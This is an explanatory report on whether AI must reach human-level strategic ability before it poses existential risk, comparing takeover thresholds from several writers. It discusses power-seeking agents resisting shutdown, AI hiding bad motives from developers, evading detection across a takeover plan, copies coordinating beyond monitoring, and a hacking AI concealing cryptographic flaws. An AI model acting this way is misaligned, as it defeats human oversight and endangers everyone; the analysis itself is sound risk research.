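# Whether strategically human-level AI must come before existential risk from AI, and how soon the risk would follow

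## The claim and where it comes from

An existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its own future. People who study such risks have long argued about how capable an AI system must be to pose one. Most of the usual answers name a general level of ability, such as matching humans at every kind of work. A more recent answer names one family of abilities, those that let generals, politicians and heads of companies get their way, and holds that the danger starts when AI agents have them.

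That answer comes from Ben Weinstein-Raun's *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), a short post published in February under the name benwr on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Its central sentence makes two claims. Existential risks from AI will come "no sooner than" the development of strategically human-level artificial agents, and they are "likely to follow soon after". The first claim sets a lower bound, meaning that AI may do plenty of harm before such agents exist, but not on an existential scale. The second forecasts a short delay, and only this claim is qualified with "likely".

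Either half of the claim could be true without the other. Strategically human-level AI might have to come before existential risk, but the risk might follow only decades later. Or strategically capable agents could be as dangerous as Weinstein-Raun fears, but some other danger from AI could arrive years before them.

### Existential risk, agents and takeover

Extinction is the most obvious kind of existential catastrophe, but not the only one. Bales (2025), in *AI & Society*, takes two more from the philosopher Toby Ord: an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. In each case, no later generation can put things right. A disaster that killed a hundred million people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

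For questions of timing, the date of the catastrophe may matter less than the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent it. Weinstein-Raun's post is about that earlier date and opens with the question of when humanity should count as having "lost the game". Most people might notice nothing on that day.

In this discussion, an agent is an AI system that makes plans and acts on them in pursuit of goals. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a person who wants to go to New York and therefore buys a flight, double-checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. A thermostat is not an agent because it makes no plans. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a language model an agent either, because the model has not chosen its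 words to advance an objective.

Agents get special attention because more power makes almost any goal easier to reach, so an agent with the wrong goals has a reason to acquire power and keep it. Carlsmith contrasts a capable agent, which might well resist people who want to switch it off, with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stay where it is.

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. The standard comparison is with other animals. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argues that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on machines much more intelligent than people. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument suggestive but far from airtight, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the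 fate of mice. People also design and train their AI systems, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans came about. Bostrom similarly notes that humanity gets the first move.

### What strategic capacity consists of

Weinstein-Raun calls an AI agent strategically superhuman if it outdoes even the best human groups at strategic action in the real world. The comparison with groups is deliberate and sets a high bar. An AI that could outwit any single diplomat would still have to outdo a foreign ministry. As Carlsmith also notes, the most important human actors have been countries, companies and movements equipped with technology, not unaided individuals.

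The definition covers strategically superhuman AI, but the claim about timing starts from strategically human-level AI. A strategically human-level agent can naturally be read as one that is about as good at real-world strategic action as capable human groups. In this report, "strategic parity" means the date on which the first such agent exists.

Strategic action is not one skill, any more than intelligence is. Weinstein-Raun lists three things that it takes at a minimum, in the world as it now stands:

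- Accurate modelling and prediction of the world across some broad domain, and above all of people, singly and in groups.
- Social skill, which includes persuasion and manipulation but also delegation and the building of coalitions.
- Robust planning and the gathering of resources over years, with the ability to change the plan fluidly when the situation changes.

The people who are best at these skills tend to be world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They get results through other people, often against opposition, and rarely do the work themselves. This is why Weinstein-Raun thinks an AI could be dangerous while still being bad at many things. It could make up for missing skills by delegating, as long as it was good at delegating and had something to offer. For example, a system that cannot physically solve a Rubik's cube can pay or persuade somebody who can. Because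 delegating requires having something to offer, the measure counts resources as well as cleverness, which commenters on the post found troublesome.

Weinstein-Raun sees two ways to build such agents without losing the game. Either the agents must have goals compatible with human interests, or people must model and enforce the limits of the agents' capabilities, with increasing accuracy as the agents improve. If somebody creates such an agent with neither safeguard, Weinstein-Raun would count that as the day humanity lost.

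The post puts the point of no return first and the deaths later, perhaps much later. After that point, humans would be "more like pawns than players", but the AI need not wipe everyone out immediately with a swarm of nanobots. People would still be useful because the AI needs bodies to do physical work. Once machines can do that work, people would probably be left without the resources they need to survive.

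### Why AGI and superintelligence mark the wrong point

Discussions of the future of AI focus mostly on three milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do roughly whatever a human mind can do, though Carlsmith notes that people also use the term for a human-like ability to learn, and sometimes for little more than "the big AI thing". Transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

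Weinstein-Raun objects that people designed these concepts to stay neutral about which capabilities will matter, which is what anyone trying to locate a point of no return needs to know. The clearest example is transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world and not by the sort of system that would produce it. Carlsmith sets the term aside for a related reason. An AI takeover would certainly be transformative, but the transformation is what forecasters are trying to predict, so it cannot also serve as the warning sign.

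AGI and superintelligence are too demanding as thresholds for existential risk. A system better than the best human at everything would be better at strategy, but it would also have many abilities that are irrelevant to taking power, and some of those may be harder for AI to acquire than strategy. The point of no return could therefore come before AI has all of them.

The error could also be in the other direction. Many people expect the decisive moment to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Weinstein-Raun points out that a very fast research loop would have to learn about people almost entirely from records, because interacting with live people during training would slow it down. Such a loop could conceivably stall before reaching superhuman strategic ability. Weinstein-Raun does not think this plausible and mentions it only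 to show that self-improvement and strategic ability are separate. Lee (2024) had made a similar distinction on the same forum two months earlier, in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*. One commenter replied there that a mind not limited by the size of a human skull would outpace people in every domain fairly quickly, in which case the order in which the abilities arrive would hardly matter.

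Because Weinstein-Raun sees strategy as what counts, he or she is most afraid of attempts to build artificial chief executives, generals and presidents, the jobs that most obviously require strategic ability rivaling that of the best humans. Weinstein-Raun concedes that the proposed threshold is about as vague as the ones it would replace, but argues that it is closer to the central problem.

### Earlier attempts to name the dangerous level

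Bostrom calls the dangerous level a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead, in technology and everything else that matters, large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The definition describes a position relative to everyone else rather than a set of skills, so what it takes to reach that position changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a forum of the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

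Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposed a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is a lead sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. The threshold is lower because an AI could destroy humanity and itself in the same attack without ever ruling anything. Sotala also had in mind an AI that acts too early and kills "merely" hundreds of millions of people. A disaster of that size before strategic parity would not contradict Weinstein-Raun's lower bound, which covers only existential risks.

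Carlsmith's later essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment* divides Bostrom's idea into four types. An AI agent has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI. A set of agents has a coordination advantage if they could take over by acting together and are able to coordinate. The other two types require no coordination. Many agents might disempower humanity through the combined effect of separate attempts to gain power, and Carlsmith distinguishes cases where these attempts would have to happen within a short period (short-term correlation) from cases where they could be spread over a long one (long-term correlation). The long-term type requires less of a coincidence, but gives people more time to notice and undo each attempt.

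Being strategically superhuman is different from each of these positions. An agent that outperforms each human group individually might still lose to all of them together, just as the best army in the world cannot conquer the rest of the world combined. In Weinstein-Raun's account, parity comes before a decisive advantage, and "soon after" means that the gap between them is short.

Carlsmith's 2021 report works from abilities instead, and so makes the closer comparison. It concerns systems with three properties:

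- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- Agentic planning: it uses models of the world to work out how to reach its objectives, and then carries out the plans.
- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people and the environment would lead to.

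The third property is less demanding than it sounds. Roughly, the system must be able to work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and must use the answer in its planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans in Carlsmith's sense but lacks this property because it models only the Go board.

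Carlsmith's phrase "some set of tasks" marks the important difference from Weinstein-Raun. An AI that surpassed every human scientist and hacker, and that understood how power is useful, would meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions even if it could not hold a coalition together and so was not strategically human-level. Whether such a system could cause an existential catastrophe is the most direct test of the lower bound. Carlsmith's definition does not settle this, because it deliberately errs towards including systems that might not be threatening, even in aggregate. In a footnote, Carlsmith is sceptical that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. Weinstein-Raun's claim comes close to proposing such a threshold, because it treats strategic parity as necessary, and as nearly sufficient if neither safeguard is in place.

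Carlsmith also puts more steps between the dangerous systems and the catastrophe. Having the systems is only the first of six premises. People must also have strong incentives to build and deploy them, safe versions must be much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive, some deployed systems must seek power in ways that do enormous damage, the power-seeking must scale up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and that must amount to an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that the systems would become feasible by 2070 and about a 5% chance that all six premises would hold by then, which implies roughly a one in thirteen chance of catastrophe if the systems become feasible. By May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%. A one in thirteen chance is high enough to count as an existential risk, so the estimates are compatible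 with risk following soon after parity, but they are harder to reconcile with the idea that humanity will probably have lost.

### Why the order of events matters

The lower bound matters in practice because it bears on whether people can learn from their mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues that alignment (giving AI systems goals compatible with human interests) has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everybody if its goals are wrong. Engineers normally fail, find the fault and try again, which would be impossible after an extinction.

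If existential risk cannot arise before strategic parity, then no critical try can come before it either. Until then, people would be able to survive their mistakes with AI, however costly, and study them. Carlsmith's essay stresses how much developers could learn from such failures. For example, they might catch an AI attempting a takeover and find out why it tried. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough in safer but sufficiently similar settings.

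Much then depends on whether AI systems below parity are similar enough to those above it. Carlsmith emphasizes one reason they may not be, which is that an AI with bad motives may actively work against efforts to discover them. A weaker system might do this badly and get caught, while its successor does it well. Carlsmith also warns that people may not know when the safe period has ended and the first critical try is under way. The change may even be gradual, with each system somewhat more likely than the last to succeed if it tried.

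The length of the delay determines how much of this learning can wait until AI reaches strategic parity with humans. If decades separated parity from the point of no return, governments and companies could observe the first strategically competent agents and adjust. If the delay were only a few months, nearly all the preparation would have to be done before parity. And if existential risk can come before parity, some of the failures people expect to learn from could kill everyone.

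## What the claim says exactly, and when it is true by definition

Measuring the delay between strategic parity and existential risk requires defining both. Weinstein-Raun's central sentence leaves four things open: whether the delay starts with human-level or superhuman agents, whether the claim covers every risk from AI or only risks from agents, whether an agent's level depends on its resources as well as its skill, and which event ends the delay. Depending on how these are settled, the lower bound is either true by definition or a claim about the world that could turn out to be false.

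### Human-level or superhuman

The definition in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* covers superhuman agents, but the sentence about timing starts from human-level ones. Weinstein-Raun then writes about building "these agents" safely, and says humanity loses on the day somebody creates one with neither compatible goals nor enforced limits. Taken literally, "these agents" are the human-level ones, so humanity would lose on the day AI reaches human level, with no delay. If the phrase means superhuman agents, the delay includes the time AI takes to go from human-level to superhuman.

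Setting the threshold at human-level rather than superhuman agents makes the first half of the claim more modest and the second half bolder. AI has to pass the human level before it becomes superhuman, so anything that refuted "no existential risk before human-level agents" would also refute the superhuman version. "Risk soon after human-level agents" is the bolder forecast because the world already contains many capable companies, ministries and armies, none of which has been able to take over the rest, and an agent that only matched them would be one more strong competitor.

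Both halves of the claim would be easier to defend if the lower bound used the human level and the short delay started from the superhuman level. But the claim would then leave out the period between the two levels, which might last weeks or decades. Measuring both halves from strategic parity includes that period.

### All risks from AI, or only risks from agents

Weinstein-Raun's opening question is about "agentic AI systems", and the post's advice is for people who work on risks from AI agents. But the sentence about timing refers to "existential risks from AI" in general. If people used an AI model with no goals of its own to design a virus that ended civilisation, that would refute the claim about all risks from AI, but not the claim about risks from agents.

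Carlsmith is more explicit about scope. His report covers only AI systems that seek power, and he says that AI could cause existential catastrophes in other ways. He also gives a reason to think those other ways are less likely. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. It is therefore harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential. This argument is reasonable for accidents but weaker for misuse, because the people behind an attack can resist attempts to stop it.

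The boundary between agents and other systems is also blurry. Carlsmith allows that an agent could consist of many interacting parts, none of which makes plans. He also counts nations and corporations as human as long as people are a central part of them. A company whose managers use AI would therefore count as human. A company in which an AI makes the plans and people only carry them out is harder to classify.

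Restricting the claim to AI agents makes it harder to refute without making it true by definition, since an agent that was brilliant at hacking but poor at strategy could still refute it by posing an existential risk. But a government deciding when to take precautions needs the broader claim, because the narrower one would remain true even if people used AI to destroy civilisation ten years before AI matched humans at strategy.

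### Skill alone, or skill plus resources

A commenter on Weinstein-Raun's post raised the problem of resources with an example. Suppose somebody builds an agent on a laptop, without compatible goals or enforced limits, and gives it little money. The agent achieves very little. Taken literally, the post seems to imply that humanity lost on the day somebody built the agent, which is plainly wrong.

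Weinstein-Raun replied that the definition covers strategic action in a particular situation, not just strategic reasoning. The agent on the laptop would be strategically superhuman only if it had the resources to act as effectively as the most capable human groups. An AI inside a perfectly sealed simulation would have no strategic power, however well it reasoned, because it couldn't affect anything outside. Weinstein-Raun added that people don't need to understand or limit systems that are obviously much worse at strategy than humans. The post specifies "increasingly accurate" limits because accuracy starts to matter as the agents approach human ability.

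This did not fully persuade the commenter, who doubted that even the best human strategists are very powerful without a lot of resources. The commenter agreed that an AI with $10 billion and better strategy than people could do real damage. But many organisations have $10 billion, and none of them is close to ruling the world. The commenter suspected an unstated assumption that an AI with good strategy would quickly dominate all human efforts, and thought it more likely that the AI would have a limited advantage at first, especially as people would have other AI systems to help them.

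If resources count toward an AI's strategic level, the same model could be far below the human level on a laptop and above it at the head of a large company, with no change in its abilities. The date of strategic parity would then depend partly on when people give AI systems money, staff and authority. Developers could not tell whether a model would cross the threshold just by testing its planning and persuasion before release.

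### Which humans the agent has to match

Another commenter asked, in effect, what happens to the standard when people become more capable. If human groups use AI to plan and negotiate, the best of them will be more capable than the best groups today, and an agent will have to do more to surpass them. AI could then become arbitrarily powerful without ever counting as strategically superhuman. The standard could instead be fixed at the level of today's human groups. But if an agent passed it with neither safeguard in place and was still no better than people using AI, it would be surprising to say that humanity had already lost.

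Carlsmith's standard of advanced capability has a similar problem. It is tied to power "in today's world", and Carlsmith acknowledges that the link between tasks and power can shift dramatically as society and technology change.

The choice of standard can decide whether the lower bound is true. Suppose an AI agent first matches the human groups of 2025 in 2030, but does not match human groups with AI tools until 2036. If the point of no return comes in 2037, the delay is seven years by the fixed standard and one year by the rising standard. If it comes in 2033, the lower bound holds by the fixed standard, because parity came three years earlier, but fails by the rising standard, because parity is still three years away.

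The commenter also pointed out that a rising standard suggests people could stay safe by keeping human groups ahead of AI agents indefinitely. Weinstein-Raun agreed this was possible in principle but did not see it as the main hope, because of "strategy-stealing". The term usually refers to the assumption that a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent of any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to gain influence. Weinstein-Raun applied the idea in reverse, arguing that AI agents could adopt many of the aids that make people more capable. An AI could not, however, copy changes to people's own brains or genes. How well people with AI tools would keep pace in practice is a separate, empirical question.

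### When the lower bound becomes circular

If resources count and the standard rises, a strategically superhuman agent is one that can outcompete the strongest human groups even when they use all their money, weapons and AI tools. Such an agent is close to being able to take over the world, so the lower bound means little more than that AI cannot take over before it is nearly able to. The claim would also be very hard to refute, because whenever a critic described a takeover by an AI that was bad at strategy, a defender could reply that any AI able to beat everyone must have been strategically superhuman.

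The claim is not quite circular, because beating each human group separately is easier than beating all of them together, and because an AI might destroy humanity without being able to rule it. For takeover, though, the lower bound would be almost useless for judging when to worry.

If only skill counts, the lower bound predicts that no AI can cause an existential catastrophe while it remains a worse strategist than capable human groups. This could be false, because an agent with poor judgement might control a large arsenal, or might have one technical ability so powerful that it hardly needed strategy. Counting only skill also makes it harder to believe that the risk would follow soon after AI reaches human-level strategy, because a brilliant strategist confined to a laptop could stay harmless for years.

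So the two halves of Weinstein-Raun's claim are easiest to defend under different definitions. Counting an AI's resources answers the objection about the laptop and makes it plausible that danger would follow soon after parity, but it also makes the lower bound nearly true by definition. Switching between the definitions would make each half look stronger than it is.

Setting the threshold at human level keeps the claim from being true by definition. Strategic parity requires an agent to do about as well as capable human groups with similar resources, not to surpass the strongest group in the world. A large company or a foreign ministry is very far from being able to take over the world, even with its whole budget and staff, and so is an agent that only performs as well as one. Parity is therefore a lower bound that takes resources into account and that evidence could still refute. The time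 an agent would need to grow from parity to world domination then correctly counts as part of the delay after parity.

### Which event to date

The last ambiguity is when the delay ends. Existential risk could "arrive" on at least four dates: when the risk first exists, at the point of no return, when humanity actually loses control of its future, or when people die. The risk first exists when the AI systems of the time could cause an existential catastrophe. People already face the risk in the looser sense that a catastrophe may lie ahead, but in that sense the lower bound would be false from the start.

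*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a 2020 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, distinguishes the point of no return from the loss of control. Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, was thinking about people who plan careers in reducing AI risk. Someone who trains for years may finish before any AI has political control of the world and still be too late to help. He therefore defines the point of no return as the day "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. He quotes Toby Ord making a similar point about existential risks in general, with climate change as an example of a danger whose effects come long after the time for action.

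Kokotajlo describes three ways it could be too late before an AI has taken over, and they relate differently to strategic parity.

The point of no return could come while a superhuman agent is still confined by its developers. In this scenario, nobody knows how to give such agents compatible goals, other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The conquest itself might take years. Whether this point comes before or after strategic parity depends on whether parity is defined by skill alone or also by resources, because the confined agent already has the skill but hardly any resources.

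Another example involves no superhuman agent. Many weak, specialised AI systems spread through the economy and speed up progress. The profits are so large that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down, and safety research falls further behind. The point of no return could then come well before strategic parity, even if the systems that finally take over are excellent strategists built years later.

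In Kokotajlo's remaining example, AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. The example is only a possibility. In *Persuasion Tools*, a more detailed post from the same year, Kokotajlo (2020) expected such tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them, so that people's collective ability to find the truth would worsen, but not massively.

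Weinstein-Raun could answer that the danger in these examples still comes from strategically capable agents, and that the earlier AI systems only make it harder to prevent. That would defend a claim about which systems do the damage, but not the claim in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, which is about when humanity has lost the game.

Kokotajlo's definition dates the point of no return by when one group, people working to reduce AI risk, loses its influence, but governments might still be able to act after that. One reader of his post objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. For example, it could be too late to prevent a catastrophe through research but not too late to prevent it through an international ban. Kokotajlo also notes that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that the process may have started already.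 In that case a single date is a simplification, and a claim that it falls before or after strategic parity can be no more precise than the date itself.

### The lag, and two readings of the lower bound

The lag is the time from strategic parity to the event in question, and it is negative if the event comes first. One history can contain several lags. If the point of no return came two years before parity and the deaths came eight years after parity, the lags would be minus two years and plus eight. The lower bound would then hold for the deaths but not for the point of no return.

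The lower bound, read strictly, means that AI poses no existential risk at all before strategic parity. This is the natural meaning of "no sooner than". On this reading, the claim is false if there is any real possibility, however small, of weaker AI causing an existential catastrophe.

The weak reading holds that nearly all existential risk from AI comes after parity. To refute this, a critic has to show that the risk before parity is large compared with the risk after it. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the two readings can differ.

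Suppose that for t years before parity, AI poses a constant yearly hazard h0, meaning the rate at which existential catastrophe occurs in a world that has so far avoided it. The probability of a catastrophe before parity is then 1 − e^(−h0·t). Suppose also that the hazard jumps to 10% a year at parity and stays there for three years. If the world reaches parity safely, the probability of a catastrophe in those three years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. Multiplying this by the probability of reaching parity safely gives the overall probability of a catastrophe in the three years after parity.

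| Yearly hazard before parity | Years before parity | Risk before parity | Risk after parity | Share of total risk that falls before parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.3% | 25.8% | about 1% |
| 1% | 3 | 3.0% | 25.2% | about 10% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2.0% | 25.4% | about 7% |
| 1% | 20 | 18.1% | 21.2% | about 46% |

The strict reading fails in every row, because the hazard before parity is never zero. The weak reading still holds in the first row, where 99% of the risk falls after parity. It is doubtful in the second row, because nine tenths may not count as "nearly all". It fails badly in the last row, even though the yearly hazard is the same as in the second. A modest danger lasting two decades can add up to almost as much risk as a severe danger lasting three years. Whether the weak reading holds therefore depends on how long AI stays dangerous but below strategic parity, as well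 as on how dangerous it is in any one year.

Nearly all the risk could come after parity without coming soon after it. If the hazard after parity were 1% a year for thirty years instead of 10% a year for three, the total risk after parity would be the same, and so would every share in the table.

Even a small share of the risk can be a serious problem. In the first row, the risk before parity is 0.3%, which would amount to about 24 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people. Someone could accept the weak reading and still think the earlier risk worth a great deal of effort to prevent.

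Reaching parity safely would not settle which reading is right either. With a hazard of 0.1% a year for three years, the world has a 99.7% chance of reaching parity safely, and even at 1% a year the chance is 97%. Safe arrival is therefore almost as likely as it would be with no risk before parity. Judging the lower bound requires examining the particular ways in which AI below the human strategic level might cause an existential catastrophe.

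## Whether an AI takeover needs human-level strategy

The possibility that gets the most attention is a takeover by an AI agent acting for itself. Weinstein-Raun states the lower bound without spelling out an argument for it, but the post's remarks on strategic skill and delegation suggest one:

1. A takeover is a contest. By definition it goes against humanity's will, so people will resist once they see it coming, and they start out with nearly all the money, weapons and computers.
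2. Human opponents notice what an agent is doing, adapt to it and coordinate with each other.
3. If the agent is worse at this than they are, they will find it and stop it before it is strong enough to ignore them.
4. If the agent is good at it, it can hire or persuade people to supply whatever skills it lacks, as with the Rubik's Cube solvers in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*.

An agent could therefore take over without being good at hacking or engineering, but not without being good at strategy.

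A weak strategist would probably fail because small risks of detection add up over a long plan. Suppose a takeover plan has 50 steps that people could notice, the agent has a 95% chance of getting away with each one, and a single slip ends the attempt. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If better strategy raised the chance per step to 99%, the overall chance would rise to about 60%. A shorter plan would also help, since an agent with only five steps would succeed 77% of the time at the original 95%. These numbers are illustrative, and real steps are not independent, because people who have seen one odd thing watch more closely for the next. Still, the argument has a gap, because an agent might make up for poor strategy with a technical ability that lets it skip most of the steps.

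People might also make some of the steps unnecessary for the agent. Sotala lists reasons developers might set an AI free or put it in charge of a large corporation: profit, crime, a belief that the AI deserves freedom, confidence that it is safe, or desperation, for instance when the developer is close to death. An AI that officially only gives advice could also end up in control if its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

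The claim about delegation holds up better. It might seem that delegation works in both directions, so that a brilliant hacker with a stolen billion dollars could hire strategists just as a strategist could hire hackers. But the hacker would have to tell good advice from bad, keep its advisers loyal and stop them from going to the police, all of which takes strategic skill. It could use another AI as its strategist, but if that AI were up to the job, strategic parity would already have arrived. (Human strategists who knowingly use AI as a weapon are a separate danger.)

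### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that could matter in a takeover, which he calls cognitive superpowers. Strategizing is only one of them. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading guide to the book's chapter on them, an AI has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Part of Weinstein-Raun's strategic capacity? |
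|---|---|---|
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition | Yes |
| Social manipulation | Recruiting people; talking its way out of confinement | Yes |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence and hardware | Partly, as a way to gather resources |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power; hijacking infrastructure | No |
| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance systems | No |
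| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | No, though it could produce the rest |

If hacking or technology research were enough by itself, the lower bound would be in doubt. Bostrom was unsure whether an AI could have some of these superpowers for long without the others. He thought building a machine with any one of them was probably as hard as building human-level AI in general. But he could imagine a huge population of human-like digital minds that outproduced everyone else without being better at strategy, or a specialised engineering AI that designed revolutionary machines and could do little else. He added, however, that the engineering AI might need much broader skills to interpret requests, cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

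Intelligence amplification looks like the most serious alternative to strategy because an AI that was excellent at AI research could give itself strategic ability. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, however, the AI improves itself until it has all six superpowers, then uses its strategic ability to plan in secret, and only then strikes. So strategic parity still comes before the takeover. The lower bound would fail only if people lost the ability to stop the process while the AI was still a poor strategist. If self-improvement were as fast as Bostrom imagined, that period might be very short, and an exception lasting a few days would matter little to the weak reading.

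The same applies to other ways an AI could turn one ability into another. A comment on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI good at manipulating people could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI with only ordinary social skills might do the same if it made enough money from hacking or business. Either AI could be a good strategist by the time it took over.

The reading guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom compared humans facing a superintelligence to mice facing a human. Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were a mouse facing an elephant, which has a far bigger brain but doesn't control the lives of mice. This objection applies more to Bostrom than to Weinstein-Raun, who argues that only some abilities bring power.

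### Winning without the skills people thought essential

Chess and Go programs have beaten the best humans without skills that humans would need to win. The first chess program to beat the world champion very likely had a worse feel for the game than the best grandmasters, but it won because it could search through many more moves. Go programs that could beat the best humans turned out to have a weakness that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. Roughly speaking, the programs could not keep track of how many stones it took to complete a loop. Before this was discovered, most people would have said that beating a champion required that skill. Similarly, an AI might take over the world without some of the skills that people would need.

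Part of this is compatible with Weinstein-Raun's claim, which is about how well an agent acts in the real world, not how it thinks. An AI that got the results of a capable foreign ministry by some method no diplomat would recognise would be strategically human-level. The examples from games cast doubt on Weinstein-Raun's list of the skills that strategy requires, but not on the threshold itself. A counterexample to the lower bound would be an agent that was worse than capable human groups at strategic action in general but still won the one contest that mattered.

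Games are also a poor guide to that contest because the players, such as chess grandmasters, can't change the rules. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI that only traded shares but did it well enough to gather a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would permanently shut down the stock markets before it tolerated such dominance, and that people would go back to buying shares in person, on paper.

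Given time to study the Go programs, players far below champion level learned to beat them. A superhuman ability can replace strategy most easily when the AI can take over before its opponents find its weak point or change the situation.

### Speed, numbers and hacking

A very fast AI might make up for weaker strategy with speed. It could do months of a human staff's work between two meetings of a government's crisis committee. But speed helps less with physical processes and other people's decisions, because the agent would still have to wait for deliveries, for factories and for the people it was trying to win over. Extra thinking time also helps little if the agent misjudges how people will react, because it could work out the wrong plan in more detail.

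Large numbers of AI systems might do more to help a takeover. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two sources of power. "Supercapability" means being very good at tasks that are useful for gaining power, which does not require unified general intelligence. "Supernumerosity" means being very numerous. Software is easy to copy, so the population of capable AI systems could grow quickly, and if they cooperated, they might together seize a great deal of power.

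How far a large number of AIs can make up for a lack of strategic skill depends on the task. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier guide in the same series, a collective superintelligence is especially good at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Some strategic work can be split this way, such as reading reports or watching hundreds of rivals at once, but deciding how to respond is harder to divide.

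However, an AI with many copies of itself could skip much of the work of building a coalition. Bostrom points out that human conspirators have to fear one another as well as informers. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty may then exclude the other twenty-five. A single unified AI wouldn't have this problem, and neither would a million copies that all wanted the same thing. Carlsmith agrees that copies of one model are more likely than other AI systems to share long-term goals, but warns that each copy might still want power for itself. People might also monitor what the copies tell each other, and because copies share weaknesses, a trick that fools one should fool the others.

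Hacking could remove more steps from a plan than any other ability. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a computer virus with superhuman skill at finding security flaws and writing deceptive emails, but no general intelligence. It could read a person's inbox, imitate a colleague and adapt itself to many kinds of hardware. If it infected the control systems of nuclear weapons, a few of those weapons might be enough to cause a global catastrophe. For human extinction, they imagine an attack on billions of sophisticated, highly autonomous robots, which don't yet exist in such numbers. The virus could do this much harm without strategy only because people had already deployed the weapons or robots it took over.

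One of an AI's abilities can develop well ahead of its others, as a recent example shows. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, working separately, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed as long as the methods have. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected. The announcement contains no evidence that the models have human-level strategic ability.

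An agent that could read or forge protected messages might not need to deceive the people who guard them, which would cut many steps out of a takeover plan. But the events of that week also support the contest argument. The companies had already told the US government about the findings, and it called for a faster move to the new standards. The companies also moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027, restricted access to the findings and kept the methods secret. The response was not perfectly coordinated, however. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the news agency AFP relayed a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend this research, which they appeared to be continuing.

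The defenders heard about the weaknesses from the people who found them, but an agent planning a takeover would have kept quiet and could have used what it knew until the switch was finished. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which is some comfort because it suggests that neither was far ahead. Superhuman hacking is much less useful against defenders who have it too. One commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an EA Forum post arguing against AI doom, made the more general point that a rogue agent's chance of gaining control depends mostly on its capabilities relative to those of other agents.

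### Destroying without ruling

The contest argument is about takeover, but an AI could cause an existential catastrophe without taking over. Sotala and Weinstein-Raun both think that an otherwise "dumb" AI could be as worrying as a superintelligence if it had a few crucial capabilities, but they disagree about which ones. Sotala's main examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Of these, only social manipulation is part of Weinstein-Raun's strategic capacity.

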